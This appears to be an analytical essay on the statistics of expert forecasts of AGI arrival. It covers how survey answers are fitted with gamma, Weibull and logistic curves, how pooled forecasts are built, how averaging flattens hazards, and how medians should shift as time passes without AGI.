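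Adamczewski treats the questions about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) as different wordings of the same question, and pools the answers with equal weight. He worries that separate results let people choose the number they prefer. Of seven articles he found that cited either result from the 2023 survey, six reported only HLMI and one reported both. Pooling prevents that selection, but the equal weights are a convention. If respondents understood FAOL as a different and more distant event, the pooled date is not a forecast of either event.

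### Fitting a curve to three points

AI Impacts fits a gamma distribution to each respondent's answers. Its density is proportional to

t^(k−1) · exp(−t/θ),

where k sets the shape and θ stretches or compresses the curve in time. When k is 1, this is the constant-hazard curve. When k is above 1, the hazard starts at zero and climbs towards 1/θ.

With k at 1.5 and θ at 17 years, this formula closely fits the median HLMI answers of 5, 20 and 50 years, reaching 10% in year 5, 50% in year 20 and 90% in year 53. Doubling θ to 34 years gives 10% in year 10 and 50% in year 40, which matches the fixed-years answers, but it gives 24% in year 20, where the median answer was 30% (our arithmetic). The change of wording therefore has roughly the same effect as doubling the time the curve takes to reach each probability.

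A gamma curve can't fit every set of three answers because it has only two parameters. The ratio between the 10% date and the median determines k, and the median then determines θ, so nothing is left to adjust for the 90% date. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report on the 2016 wave, lists median FAOL answers of 50, 100 and 200 years for 10%, 50% and 90% probability. A gamma curve through the first two reaches 90% in year 176 and about 95% in year 200 (our arithmetic). A logistic curve also has two parameters and so has the same limitation.

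#### How squared error can discard an answer

When no curve passes through all three points, the fitting method determines how far the curve misses each one. AI Impacts minimised the sum of the squared differences between the stated and fitted probabilities. Adamczewski found that this often produces a curve that fits two answers closely and the third poorly. In the bad fits, the third is always the 10% or the 90% answer.

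One respondent gave a 90% chance that AGI would arrive within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. The fit reduced the chance of a longer wait from 10% to 0.02%.

A late 90% answer can have little effect on the fitted curve because a fitted probability cannot exceed 100%. If the respondent said 90%, a curve that is too high at that date misses by at most 0.1 and adds at most 0.01 to the sum of squares. Suppose someone answers 10% in 10 years, 50% in 15 years and 90% in 150 years, perhaps because they expect current methods either to succeed soon or to fail altogether. A gamma curve through the first two points reaches 90% in year 21 and is almost at 100% long before year 150. Moving the curve far enough to match the third answer would add much more than 0.01 to the sum of squares at the other two points (our arithmetic).

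Adamczewski recommends the log loss instead. For a stated probability p and a fitted probability q, it is

−[p·ln(q) + (1 − p)·ln(1 − q)].

The second term of the log loss grows without limit as the fitted probability q approaches 100%, so a curve that nearly rules out late arrival incurs a large penalty if the expert gave it a 10% chance. Under squared error, fitting 99.98% to a stated 90% is about as bad as fitting 60% to a stated 50%. Measured by how far the log loss rises above its minimum, the first error is more than 25 times as bad (our arithmetic).

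#### Why the choice of family hardly moves the total

Adamczewski estimates that squared error produces extremely poor fits for more than 15% of the data. He then replaced the gamma curves with "flexible" ones, which pass exactly through all three points. He developed these curves himself, and the software that produces them is a paid service, so he had some incentive to find that they mattered. But they barely changed the aggregate. Log loss, the Weibull distribution and the generalised gamma also made little difference.

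He says he doesn't fully understand why the effect is so small, except that most of the original fits were acceptable. The limit on the size of the errors helps explain this. If 15% of the curves are 10 percentage points too high at some date, the average over all respondents is only 1.5 points too high (our arithmetic).

That reasoning applies near the dates and probabilities that people gave. It is weaker for FAOL, where much of the published curve is extrapolation. The median fixed-years answers stop at 10% in year 50. A gamma curve with k = 2 and θ = 94 years fits them well and reaches 50% in year 158. A logistic curve through the 2% and 10% points in those answers reaches 50% in year 89, and a curve with an exponentially rising hazard does so in year 94 (our arithmetic). The traditional alternatives that Adamczewski names are closely related to the gamma distribution, so his result doesn't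 show that a logistic curve would leave the FAOL median unchanged.

### Combining hundreds of curves

AI Impacts combines the fitted curves by taking the mean of their probabilities at each date. Adamczewski compares this with two other rules, the median of the probabilities and the geometric mean of the odds. The geometric mean multiplies the odds of n forecasters together and takes the nth root, which is the same as averaging their log-odds.

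He illustrates the difference with two forecasters. If they give 1% and 10%, the mean is 5.5%. Their odds are 1 to 99 and 1 to 9, so the geometric mean is about 1 to 30, or 3.2%. If the first forecaster lowers their estimate from 1% to 0.1%, the mean hardly moves, falling to 5.05%, but the geometric mean of odds drops to 1.0%. (With only two forecasts, the median equals the mean.)

The geometric mean's sensitivity to a forecast of 0.1% is useful if the forecaster has strong evidence, which would have little effect on the arithmetic mean. But if the forecaster is merely overconfident, the same sensitivity lowers the group's combined estimate without good reason.

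#### Answers of 0% and 100%

The geometric mean of odds breaks down on the survey data because many respondents give probabilities of exactly 0% or 100%. A single answer of 0% has odds of zero, which makes the whole product zero. An answer of 100% has infinite odds, and if both occur, the product is undefined. The median chance of FAOL within 10 years, for example, was 0%, and more than a quarter of respondents were certain that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2073. Even where nobody gives such an answer, the fitted curves often come so close to 0 or 1 that a computer rounds them to exactly 0 or 1.

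One remedy is to replace extreme answers with a less extreme limit, but the result then depends heavily on the limit chosen. Suppose nine forecasters say 50% and one says 0%. Replacing the zero with 1% gives a combined forecast of 39%, while replacing it with 0.01% gives 28% (our arithmetic). Adamczewski found that the ordinary mean roughly matches the geometric mean with limits at 10% and 90%. He considers this an extreme choice of limits, since half the respondents had to give dates for exactly those probabilities.

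Averaging the years instead of the probabilities also fails, because the answers have no upper limit and a few respondents gave enormous ones. For a 50% chance of HLMI, the median answer was 20 years and the mean was about 1,310. For a 90% chance, the mean was 457,000 years.

#### Mean or median

The median avoids both problems. It also gives the same curve whether one takes the median probability at each date or the median date at each probability, because half the respondents give a probability of at least 50% by a given year exactly when half of their 50% dates fall in or before that year.

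The mean and the median produce very different curves when opinion is lopsided. For 2040 and 2060, most respondents give FAOL a probability near zero and a minority give a high probability, so the mean is well above the median. By 2080 and 2100, one large group is near 0% and another is near 100%. As more individual curves rise, the median moves quickly from the low group to the high one, while the mean climbs slowly. The median curve therefore starts rising later than the mean curve and levels off sooner.

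Adamczewski's recalculations show the size of the effect.

| Event and rule | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both pooled, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The last row changes both the event and the rule, but the 80% column shows that the rule matters by itself. Pooling the two events with the mean would put the 80% date between 2110 and 2843, while the median puts it in 2103. By our calculation, the mean would give a pooled probability below 65% for 2103, because HLMI is still below 80% then and FAOL is below 50%.

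The year 2843 shows how much a minority can influence the mean. If a fifth of respondents expect FAOL to take many centuries, their curves can keep the average below 80% for most of that time, however sure the others are. The median can instead ignore a large minority. If 51 of 100 people say 1% and 49 say 99%, the median is 1%, and it jumps to 99% if two people change their minds. Adamczewski prefers the median, but he reports "very low" confidence that it is an improvement.

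He is much more confident that a published curve should show how widely respondents disagree. On his pooled curve the chance of full automation by 2048 is 20%, but a quarter of respondents put it below 1% and another quarter above 60%. The narrow band around AI Impacts' published curves shows only how precisely the survey measured the average. A band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole chart.

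#### How averaging changes the shape

The combined curve can have a different shape from the individual curves. If every respondent assumed a constant hazard but they disagreed about the rate, the mean of their curves would have a falling hazard and a heavy tail, like the forecast of one person who is unsure of the rate.

Combining logistic curves with the geometric mean of odds gives another logistic curve, because this method averages their log-odds, which are straight lines. Averaging their probabilities generally doesn't. Suppose that two forecasters both have logistic curves with a width of 5 years, one with a median 20 years away and the other with a median 60 years away. Both methods put the combined median in year 40. By our arithmetic, the range from the 10% to the 90% date runs from year 13 to year 67 with the mean of probabilities, but only from year 29 to year 51 with the geometric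 mean of odds. The geometric mean also makes year 40 the most likely date, though both forecasters consider it very unlikely. The mean of probabilities is the better choice for someone who thinks that one of the two forecasters is right but doesn't know which.

### Curves that forecasters draw themselves

Survey respondents type numbers into boxes and never see the curve that AI Impacts fits to them. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, users shape the whole curve on the screen before they submit it. They build it from one or more logistic components, setting the centre and width of each and the weight it carries. With weights wᵢ that add up to 1, the result is

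F(t) = Σ wᵢ / (1 + exp(−(t − μᵢ)/sᵢ)).

A user can combine several components to express beliefs that a single logistic curve cannot represent. For example, they might put 60% on a component centred 8 years away with a width of 1.5 years, and 40% on another centred 35 years away with a width of 8 years. The combined curve reaches 10% in year 5, 50% in year 10 and 90% in year 44. A single logistic curve with the same 10% and 50% dates would reach 90% in year 15 (our arithmetic).

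This method removes the error from fitting, but the tool still influences the answer. On an evenly spaced time axis, a user who uses only one component submits a symmetric forecast, whether or not they have a reason to think the probability falls off as quickly after the peak as before it. The logistic shape may therefore come from the interface rather than the user's beliefs about AI.

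## Do expert estimates fit an exponential or a logistic curve?

Survey answers are a better test of whether estimates are exponential or logistic than Metaculus forecasts, which get their logistic shape from the platform. Survey respondents give only three dates or three probabilities, so the format doesn't impose a curve on their answers.

Most of these answers fit neither curve. They imply that the yearly chance of AGI, if it hasn't already arrived, rises for decades, whereas an exponential curve keeps that chance constant. They also usually give late arrival a higher probability than a logistic curve does. The averaged curves that AI Impacts publishes are almost exactly exponential up to the median, even though the typical answers behind them are not.

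### A test that needs only three dates

On a constant-hazard curve, the median is 6.58 times as far away as the 10% date, and the 90% date is 3.32 times as far away as the median. If a survey reports quartiles, the median should be 2.41 times as far away as the 25% date, and the 75% date twice as far away as the median. A logistic curve is symmetric, so the 10% and 90% dates must be equally far from the median, and so must the 25% and 75% dates.

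Real answers rarely pass either test exactly. The Weibull distribution gives a way to measure how far off they are. Its cumulative curve is

F(t) = 1 − exp(−(t/s)^k),

where s stretches the curve in time and k sets its shape. The hazard is proportional to t^(k−1). It is constant if k is 1, doubles whenever the elapsed time doubles if k is 2, and falls over time if k is below 1.

Any two points of a forecast determine k. With the accumulated hazard H = −ln(1 − F) at each point,

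k = ln(H₂/H₁) / ln(t₂/t₁).

Suppose someone gives AGI a 10% chance within 5 years and 50% within 20. The accumulated hazards are 0.105 and 0.693, a ratio of 6.58, and the times differ by a factor of 4, so the Weibull shape parameter k is ln 6.58 / ln 4 = 1.36. If the person also gives a probability for a date after the median, the same calculation on the last two points gives a second value of k. If the two values agree, a single Weibull curve passes through all three points.

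We use k only as a rough measure. Taken literally, a k above 1 means that the hazard is exactly zero on the day of the survey, which few people would believe. The value of k also depends on which day we count from, while the gaps around the median do not.

### What the typical answers imply

The newest full set of dates comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 panel, whose conditional quartiles were 2039, 2050 and 2065. For the 2023 AI Impacts survey, Adamczewski lists the median answers of respondents who were asked for years, and the report on the 2016 wave does the same for FAOL. The oldest set comes from *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), for which Müller and Bostrom asked about 550 people in 2012 and 2013 and received 170 replies. They defined HLMI as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human, a much lower bar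 than AI Impacts' "every task".

The table shows the results of both tests, which we calculated ourselves. For the logistic column, we added the gap between the lower date and the median to the median. For the constant-hazard column, we used only the median.

| Estimate | Stated dates, in years from the survey | k before the median | k after the median | Last date if logistic | Last date if constant hazard |
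|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 (25/50/75%, conditional) | 13, 24, 39 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 35 | 48 |
| AI Impacts 2023, HLMI (10/50/90%) | 5, 20, 50 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 35 | 66 |
| AI Impacts 2023, FAOL (10/50/90%) | 40, 70, 100 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 100 | 233 |
| AI Impacts 2016, FAOL (10/50/90%) | 50, 100, 200 | 2.7 | 1.7 | 150 | 332 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 (10/50/90%) | 9, 27, 62 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 45 | 90 |

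Every value of k is above 1, so all five sets of estimates imply a rising hazard. In four of them, the last date falls between the dates predicted by a logistic curve and a constant hazard. For example, the typical HLMI respondent gave 50 years for a 90% chance, roughly halfway between the logistic prediction of 35 years and the constant-hazard prediction of 66.

An exponentially rising hazard does not fit these HLMI answers either. They imply an average hazard of 2.1% a year over the first 5 years, 3.9% from year 5 to year 20 and 5.4% from year 20 to year 50, so the hazard rises more and more slowly. A hazard that grew exponentially, at 6% a year, would match the 10% and 50% dates but would put the 90% date at year 36, 14 years earlier than the respondents said (our arithmetic).

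The 2024 wave doesn't yet help show whether an exponential or a logistic curve fits better. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives only the wave's 50% dates, and either curve can pass through a single point.

#### The 2026 panel without its condition

Without the condition, the panel's probabilities for 2039, 2050 and 2065 are about 20%, 40% and 60%, so k is 1.35 up to 2050 and 1.2 afterwards. The average hazard rises from 1.7% a year until 2039 to 2.6% between 2039 and 2050, then hardly changes, at 2.7% between 2050 and 2065 (our arithmetic).

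A logistic curve through the first two of these points would reach 60% in 2059, and a constant hazard through the 2050 point would reach it in 2069. The panel's date, 2065, is again in between. Slower growth in computing power might cause a peak around 2030, but the panel's figures can't show whether there is one, because the earliest date is 2039 and the 13-year average would hide a short peak.

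#### The one logistic case

The 2023 FAOL answers pass the logistic test exactly, with 30 years on either side of the median. A logistic curve with a width of 13.7 years fits all three dates, but so does a Weibull curve with k = 3.37, because Weibull curves are almost symmetric when k is between 3 and 4. The curves differ mainly at the edges. In year 20, the logistic curve gives 2.5% and the Weibull curve gives 1.0% (our arithmetic).

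Answers from respondents who were asked for probabilities instead of years could in principle show whether the exponential or the logistic curve fits better. Their median answer for year 20 was 2%, which lies between the two curves. For year 50 it was 10%, while both curves are near 20%. The wording of the question therefore affects the estimates more than the choice between the two formulas does.

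The 2016 answers to the same question make the symmetry look even less meaningful. They were 50, 100 and 200 years, which have equal ratios rather than equal gaps, so they fit a log-logistic curve, on which the odds grow as a power of the elapsed time. Researchers may have changed their minds about the shape of the curve within seven years, but it seems more likely that both sets of answers are just convenient round numbers.

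#### Early and late respondents

Individual respondents could have quite different curves from the typical one. Adamczewski's tables also give the 15th and 85th percentiles of each answer, which we call the early and late ends. For example, the early end for a 50% chance of HLMI is 7 years, which means 15% of respondents answered 7 years or sooner.

| Answers in the 2023 survey | 10% | 50% | 90% | k before the median | k after the median |
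|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, early end | 2 years | 7 years | 15 years | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| HLMI, late end | 20 years | 50 years | 100 years | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| FAOL, early end | 10 years | 20 years | 35 years | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| FAOL, late end | 100 years | 200 years | 500 years | 2.7 | 1.3 |

The hazard rises in every row (our arithmetic), not only in the middle of the distribution. In every row, the gap after the median is also larger than the gap before it, which counts against a logistic curve. However, each column is ranked separately, so the person at the 15th percentile for the 10% date may not be the person at the 15th percentile for the 90% date.

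#### Groups and "never" in the oldest survey

Müller and Bostrom's figures show that combining people's answers can create a lopsided forecast. For the whole sample, the gap after the median is 35 years and the gap before it is 18, a ratio of 1.9. By our calculation, none of the four groups they surveyed has a ratio that high.

- 72 participants in conferences on artificial general intelligence gave 2022, 2040 and 2065, a ratio of 1.4.
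- 43 participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI gave 2023, 2048 and 2080, a ratio of 1.3.
- 26 members of a Greek AI association gave 2020, 2050 and 2093, a ratio of 1.4.
- 29 of the most cited authors in the field gave 2024, 2050 and 2070, a ratio of 0.8.

The most cited authors are the only group in any of these surveys whose forecast has less time after the median than before it. The group had 29 people, so a few different answers could have reversed this.

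Respondents could tick "never" instead of choosing a year. Seven did so for the 50% date and 28, or 16.5%, for the 90% date. If the seven are among the 28, the other 21 expected the probability to reach 50% but never 90%. Their curves level off below 90%, so an exponential or logistic curve that rises to 100% cannot fit them.

Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of their averages. If they also left them out of the medians, the 90% date of 2075 is too early for the whole group. Counting "never" as later than any year would move the median to the 60th percentile of the years named (our arithmetic). The forecast would then skew even further towards late arrival and fit a logistic curve even less well.

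### How averaging turns rising hazards into flat ones

The averaged curve, which readers of the AI Impacts surveys usually see, fits a constant hazard surprisingly well. With a constant hazard, the median is 6.58 times as far away as the 10% date (our arithmetic). In the 2022 wave, Grace and colleagues reported a 10% chance of HLMI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2060, a ratio of 5.4. In 2023, the HLMI dates were 2027 and 2047, a ratio of 6.0. The FAOL dates that year were 2037 and 2116, a ratio of 6.6.

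Adamczewski's 20%, 50% and 80% dates show what happens after the median. We converted them into the average hazard between each pair of dates.

| Curve from the 2023 survey | Dates for 20%, 50%, 80% | Hazard up to 20% | From 20% to 50% | From 50% to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean | 2031, 2047, 2110 | 2.8% a year | 2.9% a year | 1.5% a year |
| FAOL, mean | 2051, 2110, 2843 | 0.80% a year | 0.80% a year | 0.13% a year |
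| Both pooled, median | 2048, 2073, 2103 | 0.9% a year | 1.9% a year | 3.1% a year |

Both averaged curves start exponential, then develop a heavy tail. If the HLMI hazard had stayed at 2.9%, the curve would have reached 80% in 2079 instead of 2110. The FAOL average flattens because a minority of experts expect a very long wait, and Adamczewski finds that their fitted curves still lower the average in 2500.

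#### Why disagreement lowers the hazard

Disagreement between experts makes the hazard in their averaged forecast fall over time, just as one person's uncertainty about the rate does. If one expert estimates a constant hazard of 10% a year and another estimates 1%, the hazard in their averaged forecast starts at 5.5% and falls to 3.6% after 10 years, 2.3% after 20 and 1.6% after 30. By year 30, the first expert's forecast contributes only 6% of the remaining probability that AGI has not arrived (our arithmetic).

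However, neither expert has changed their mind or expects the hazard to fall. A reader would have reason to expect a fall only if they adopted the average as their own belief and treated the experts' estimates as rival hypotheses.

This effect can hide a rising hazard. For example, two forecasters might have curves with a k of 1.34, about the same as the typical HLMI answers, and medians 10 and 60 years away. Each forecaster's hazard rises every year, but the averaged hazard peaks at 3.8% around year 8, then falls to 2.9% by year 20 and 1.6% by year 40 (our arithmetic). With many forecasters whose medians are spread more evenly, the rise and fall can cancel for decades, which would produce the flat stretch in the survey curves.

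In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) studies the same problem in a different setting. Zhao proves that a curve combining many tasks can make an AI agent appear less likely to fail as it gets further into a task, even when the failure rate within each task is constant. Several analysts had inferred a falling failure rate from such curves. In one simulation, constant rates produced a combined curve with a fitted k of 0.53.

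Averaging constant-hazard curves can never produce a rising hazard. If everyone's curve is Weibull with the same k, and their hazards differ only by a constant factor, then an average that is also Weibull has a k no higher than theirs. The averaged survey curves have a k of about 1 up to the median, so if this result roughly applies to them, respondents' own values are probably at least 1 and could be much higher. The typical values from their answers range from 1.3 to 3.4, which is consistent with this.

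An average that looks exponential is therefore poor evidence that AI researchers expect a constant hazard. The individual answers are a better guide to what a typical researcher believes. The average is the right curve for someone who considers each respondent equally likely to be correct, but using it also means accepting its heavy tail.

#### The median curve

Adamczewski's preferred curve takes the median probability at each date. It is nearly symmetric, with gaps of 25 and 30 years on either side of its median, and its hazard rises throughout. This is because, if forecasters keep the same order of optimism at every date, the median curve is the middle forecaster's own curve. Unlike the mean, it therefore keeps the shape of an individual forecast.

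The median curve still isn't strong evidence for a logistic shape. A logistic curve is off by two or three years at the outer dates, but a Weibull curve with a k of 1.7 is off by no more than about two (our arithmetic). The median curve also gives the HLMI and FAOL answers equal weight, so the respondent in the middle is likely to have either a late date for HLMI or an early date for FAOL, which is typical of neither group. For 2103, when the median curve reaches 80%, the middle half of respondents' estimates range from 25% to 100%.

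Taking the median instead of the mean and pooling the two questions changes the apparent shape from exponential with a heavy tail to nearly logistic.

### A straight line in the 2016 survey

Turchin draws a different conclusion from the flatness of the averaged curve. He describes the 2016 survey's forecast as "almost linear" between 2023 and 2043, rising about 1.25 percentage points a year. From this he derives a 12.5% chance of AI before 2027 and almost 15% before 2030. He thinks it is more prudent to take these early probabilities at face value, and that dismissing them as noise would be arbitrary.

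His reading of the curve is sound, but it doesn't support his view that the chance of AGI grows exponentially. On a straight line, AGI is as likely to arrive in year 5 as in year 25. The table compares the line with two other curves (our arithmetic). One has a constant hazard and the 2016 survey's median of 45 years. We chose the other to illustrate steep growth. Its hazard grows tenfold each decade, and the curve reaches the same probability as the line in year 25.

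| Curve | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, 1.25 points a year | 6.3% | 12.5% | 31% |
| Constant hazard, median in year 45 | 7.4% | 14% | 32% |
| Hazard growing tenfold a decade | 0.3% | 1.1% | 31% |

The straight line is within two percentage points of the constant-hazard curve at each date, so it is probably the beginning of the same nearly exponential average that appears in the later waves. The steep curve, by contrast, gives the first five years less than a twentieth of the probability that the survey does.

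This creates a problem for Turchin's practical argument. He compares AGI with a bridge that might collapse. An engineer needs to know the earliest plausible time of failure, not the average one, so Turchin proposes preparing for the date when the probability of AGI reaches 5%. That date is 4 years away on the straight line and 16 years away on the steep curve (our arithmetic). If the two give the same probability at year 25, exponential growth lowers the near-term risk. Exponential growth is compatible with early danger only if the whole curve moves earlier. Turchin moves it based on trends in hardware and neural networks, but the survey does not support that step.

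He could reply that averaging has hidden the exponential growth. If one expert were certain of 2030, another of 2031 and so on, the average of their curves would be a straight line, even though each curve was a vertical jump. At least one forecaster he cites does describe a peaked curve. The blogger behind Bayesian Investor wrote in 2017 that the yearly probability of AGI would peak in the mid to late 2030s, and that if AGI did not arrive by 2100, the approach behind this estimate was mistaken.

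The individual answers from 2023 allow a rough check of this reply. A logistic curve based on tenfold growth per decade takes 19 years to rise from 10% to 90%. The typical HLMI respondent put 45 years between those two probabilities, and the typical FAOL respondent put 60. At the early end of the HLMI answers, the gap was 13 years. Some researchers may therefore expect growth that steep, but the typical respondent does not.

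### How far three round numbers can be trusted

Two points determine a Weibull or logistic curve, so only the third date can show that the curve fits badly. That date is usually a round number. Of the 18 dates we took from the 2023 survey, all are multiples of 5 except the early estimates of 2 and 7 years for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

Small changes in these numbers would change how well each curve fits. If the typical HLMI respondent had given 3 years instead of 5 for a 10% chance, the median would be 6.7 times as far away as the 10% date, almost exactly the ratio a constant hazard requires. If the typical FAOL respondent had given 150 years instead of 100 for a 90% chance, k after the median would fall from 3.4 to 1.6, and the perfect symmetry would disappear (our arithmetic). A respondent who hesitates between 100 and 150 years probably isn't expressing an opinion about the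 shape of a curve.

Asking for probabilities instead of years also changes the shape of the forecast. At the optimistic end of the HLMI answers, where only 15% of respondents gave higher figures, the chances were 50% within 10 years, 75% within 20 and 95% within 40. A constant hazard of 6.9% a year gives almost the same figures: 50%, 75% and 94%. Optimists asked for years gave answers with a k of about 1.5. The survey's best example of an exponential forecast therefore appears only when the question asks for probabilities, and it may also come from a habit of halving the remaining doubt at each step.

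With the same wording, the typical HLMI answers of 10%, 30% and 50% imply a hazard that rises and then falls. For FAOL, the 2% and 10% answers give a k of 1.8, compared with 3.4 from the group that was asked for years. The 1.8 is uncertain, since k would be 2.6 if the 2% answer had been 1%, and 1.4 if it had been 3% (our arithmetic). We can therefore be more confident about the direction of the hazard than about its steepness.

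The choice of respondents probably affects the dates more than the shape of the curve. Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about their field. If optimism brings all of a person's dates closer by the same proportion, their k stays the same. But a survey with too many people of one outlook also has too little disagreement, so its average will have a thinner tail than that of a broader sample.

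### What has become of earlier forecasts

A long series of smaller milestones could show which curve was right, but a single event like the arrival of AGI cannot. If researchers gave 10%, 50% and 90% dates for 100 different tasks, about 10 tasks should be done by their 10% dates, 50 by their 50% dates and 90 by their 90% dates. Too many early or late completions would show which part of the curve was wrong.

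The AI Impacts surveys come close to such a series, but they can't yet be scored cleanly. In 2023, researchers estimated when AI would be able to do 39 tasks, and for all but six the averaged forecast reached a 50% chance by 2033. Grace and colleagues found that, of the 18 tasks also in the 2016 survey, 15 now had later predicted dates.

That could have happened even if the 2016 respondents weren't too optimistic, because the organisers kept the old tasks on the list whether or not they thought AI could already do them. Suppose researchers in 2016 had expected AI to do a task by 2021, and it did so in 2020. A respondent in 2023 who didn't know this, or was unsure whether the result counted, would name a date after 2023. The forecast would appear to have moved later, even though the 2016 forecast was a year too late.

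A more recent forecast looks likely to prove too cautious. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how long METR's time horizon for 80% success would be by the end of the year. It was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster (a person with a strong record on forecasting questions) 3.5, and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. In less than three weeks, the time horizon had risen by 84% of the increase that experts expected over more than eight months (our arithmetic). However, this is a single benchmark, and one strong system can raise the result sharply.

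The same experts gave an even chance that the horizon would reach eight hours by 2030. Growing from 3 hours and 6 minutes to eight hours takes 1.4 doublings, so if the horizon doubles every seven months, it would reach eight hours in early 2027 (our arithmetic). Either the experts expect the trend to slow sharply, or they do not extrapolate it at all. If they do not extrapolate it, the hazard in their AGI forecasts probably rises too slowly in the coming years.

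Some older predictions of AGI erred in the other direction, by being too early. Müller and Bostrom reproduce a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists, 17% of whom expected computers to show adult human intelligence in 20 years. At a 2006 conference for the 50th anniversary of the Dartmouth workshop, 5% of respondents thought machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence within 10 years, 41% said more than 50 years, and 41% said never. These figures are shares of people, not probabilities, so they show only that the most optimistic minority was wrong each time. Müller and Bostrom also note that predictions tend to cluster around 25 years ahead, regardless of when they are made. Their own survey's median was 27 years away. The AI Impacts medians for HLMI don't fit that pattern, having fallen from 45 years away in 2016 to 18 in 2024.

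Even the arrival of AGI may not settle which forecasts were right, because researchers may disagree about whether it has arrived. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports a poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews, which defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. In this small sample, 22.3% said that AGI already exists, so they would put its probability at 100% today. Another 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years, while 52.4% thought that it still needs a fundamental breakthrough. The Forecasting Research Institute avoids such disputes by asking when most of its own panellists will agree that AGI exists, so its dates include the time it takes to convince them.

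## What the choice of curve changes: near-term odds, late arrival and revision

Two forecasters who both put the median for AGI 20 years away can still disagree about the chance of AGI in the next few years and about how far the forecast should move if those years pass without it. The median is only one point on each curve, and the shape each forecaster assumes determines the rest.

### Three forecasts with the same median

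We compare three curves with a 20-year median. The first has a constant hazard of 3.5% a year. The second is the heavy-tailed curve from the time-invariant version of Laplace's rule, F(t) = 1 − 20/(20 + t). The third is a logistic curve with a width of 6.8 years, shown below with and without a correction (our arithmetic).

| Years from now | Constant hazard | Heavy tail | Logistic | Logistic, corrected |
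|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| 5 | 16% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| 10 | 29% | 33% | 19% | 16% |
| 20 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 50 | 82% | 71% | 99% | 99% |
| 100 | 97% | 83% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The heavy-tailed curve gives the highest chance of AGI within five years and also the highest chance of a wait of over 50 years, because its hazard starts at 5% a year and then falls.

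The logistic curve needs correcting because it extends indefinitely into the past. With these settings it puts 5% of the probability before today, although the forecaster knows that AGI has not arrived. The remedy is to subtract that 5% and rescale the rest to 100%:

(F(t) − F(0)) / (1 − F(0)).

This lowers the five-year probability from 10% to 5% and moves the median to 20.7 years. The last column also moves the centre of the curve from year 20 to year 19.2, which brings the median back to 20.

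### When ten years pass without AGI

Suppose ten years pass and the forecasters learn only that AGI has not arrived. The table shows each forecaster's median remaining wait at that point (our arithmetic). The logistic column uses the original curve because ruling out arrival by year 10 also removes the misplaced 5%.

| Years without AGI | Constant hazard | Heavy tail | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
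| 10 | 20 more years | 30 more years | 13 more years |
| 20 | 20 more years | 40 more years | 7 more years |
| 40 | 20 more years | 60 more years | 5 more years |

The constant-hazard forecast for the next m years never changes, because the probability that AGI does not arrive in that time is exp(−λ(t + m)) / exp(−λt) = exp(−λm), however long the wait t has been. Statisticians call this memorylessness.

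A forecast can therefore stay "20 years away" without being inconsistent, though people often mock AI predictions for this. A forecaster who was certain of a 3.5% hazard in 1966 should have said "20 years" then, and again in 1986 and 2006.

That certainty would be hard to defend by 2026. Each 20-year period had an even chance of producing AGI, so the chance of three failures in a row was only 1 in 8. A forecaster who was at all unsure of the rate should have lowered their estimate of it, and so expected a longer wait, unless signs of progress had made up for the failures.

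Each year that passes without AGI should move the median date later by the probability density today divided by twice the density at the median. In the first year, the median moves by one year on the constant-hazard curve, two years on the heavy-tailed curve and about five weeks on the logistic curve (our arithmetic).

### Non-arrival alone never moves a median date earlier

The remaining wait can shrink, as it does on the logistic curve, but the median date cannot move earlier just because time has passed. The proof is short. If AGI has not arrived by time T, the probability that it arrives by a later time t changes from F(t) to

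G(t) = (F(t) − F(T)) / (1 − F(T)).

The difference between the old and new probabilities is

F(t) − G(t) = F(T)·(1 − F(t)) / (1 − F(T)).

No factor on the right can be negative, so G(t) is never higher than F(t). G therefore cannot reach 50%, 10% or any other probability sooner than the old curve, F. This holds for any shape of F, including mixtures.

A median moves earlier only if the evidence, the people answering, or their model of how AGI will come about has changed.

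### Why the survey medians moved earlier

By Portfolio's figures, the AI Impacts median for HLMI moved from 2061 in the 2016 wave to 2042 in the 2024 wave. If the 2016 respondents had assumed a constant hazard and learned only that HLMI had not arrived, their median would have moved from 2061 to 2069 by December 2024. With the moderately rising hazard that typical HLMI answers imply (a Weibull k of 1.4), it would have moved to about 2064. The actual 2024 median is 22 to 27 years earlier than these projections (our arithmetic).

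Changed wording is an unlikely explanation. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), almost all the questions were identical in the first three waves.

Grace explains that the survey invited authors from two publication venues before 2023 and from six in 2023. The 2023 wave also had the largest shift, 13 years according to Grace and colleagues, and some of that may come from asking different people. The 2024 wave also drew on six venues, yet its median was another five years earlier. Its response rate was lower, so the mix of people who replied could still have differed.

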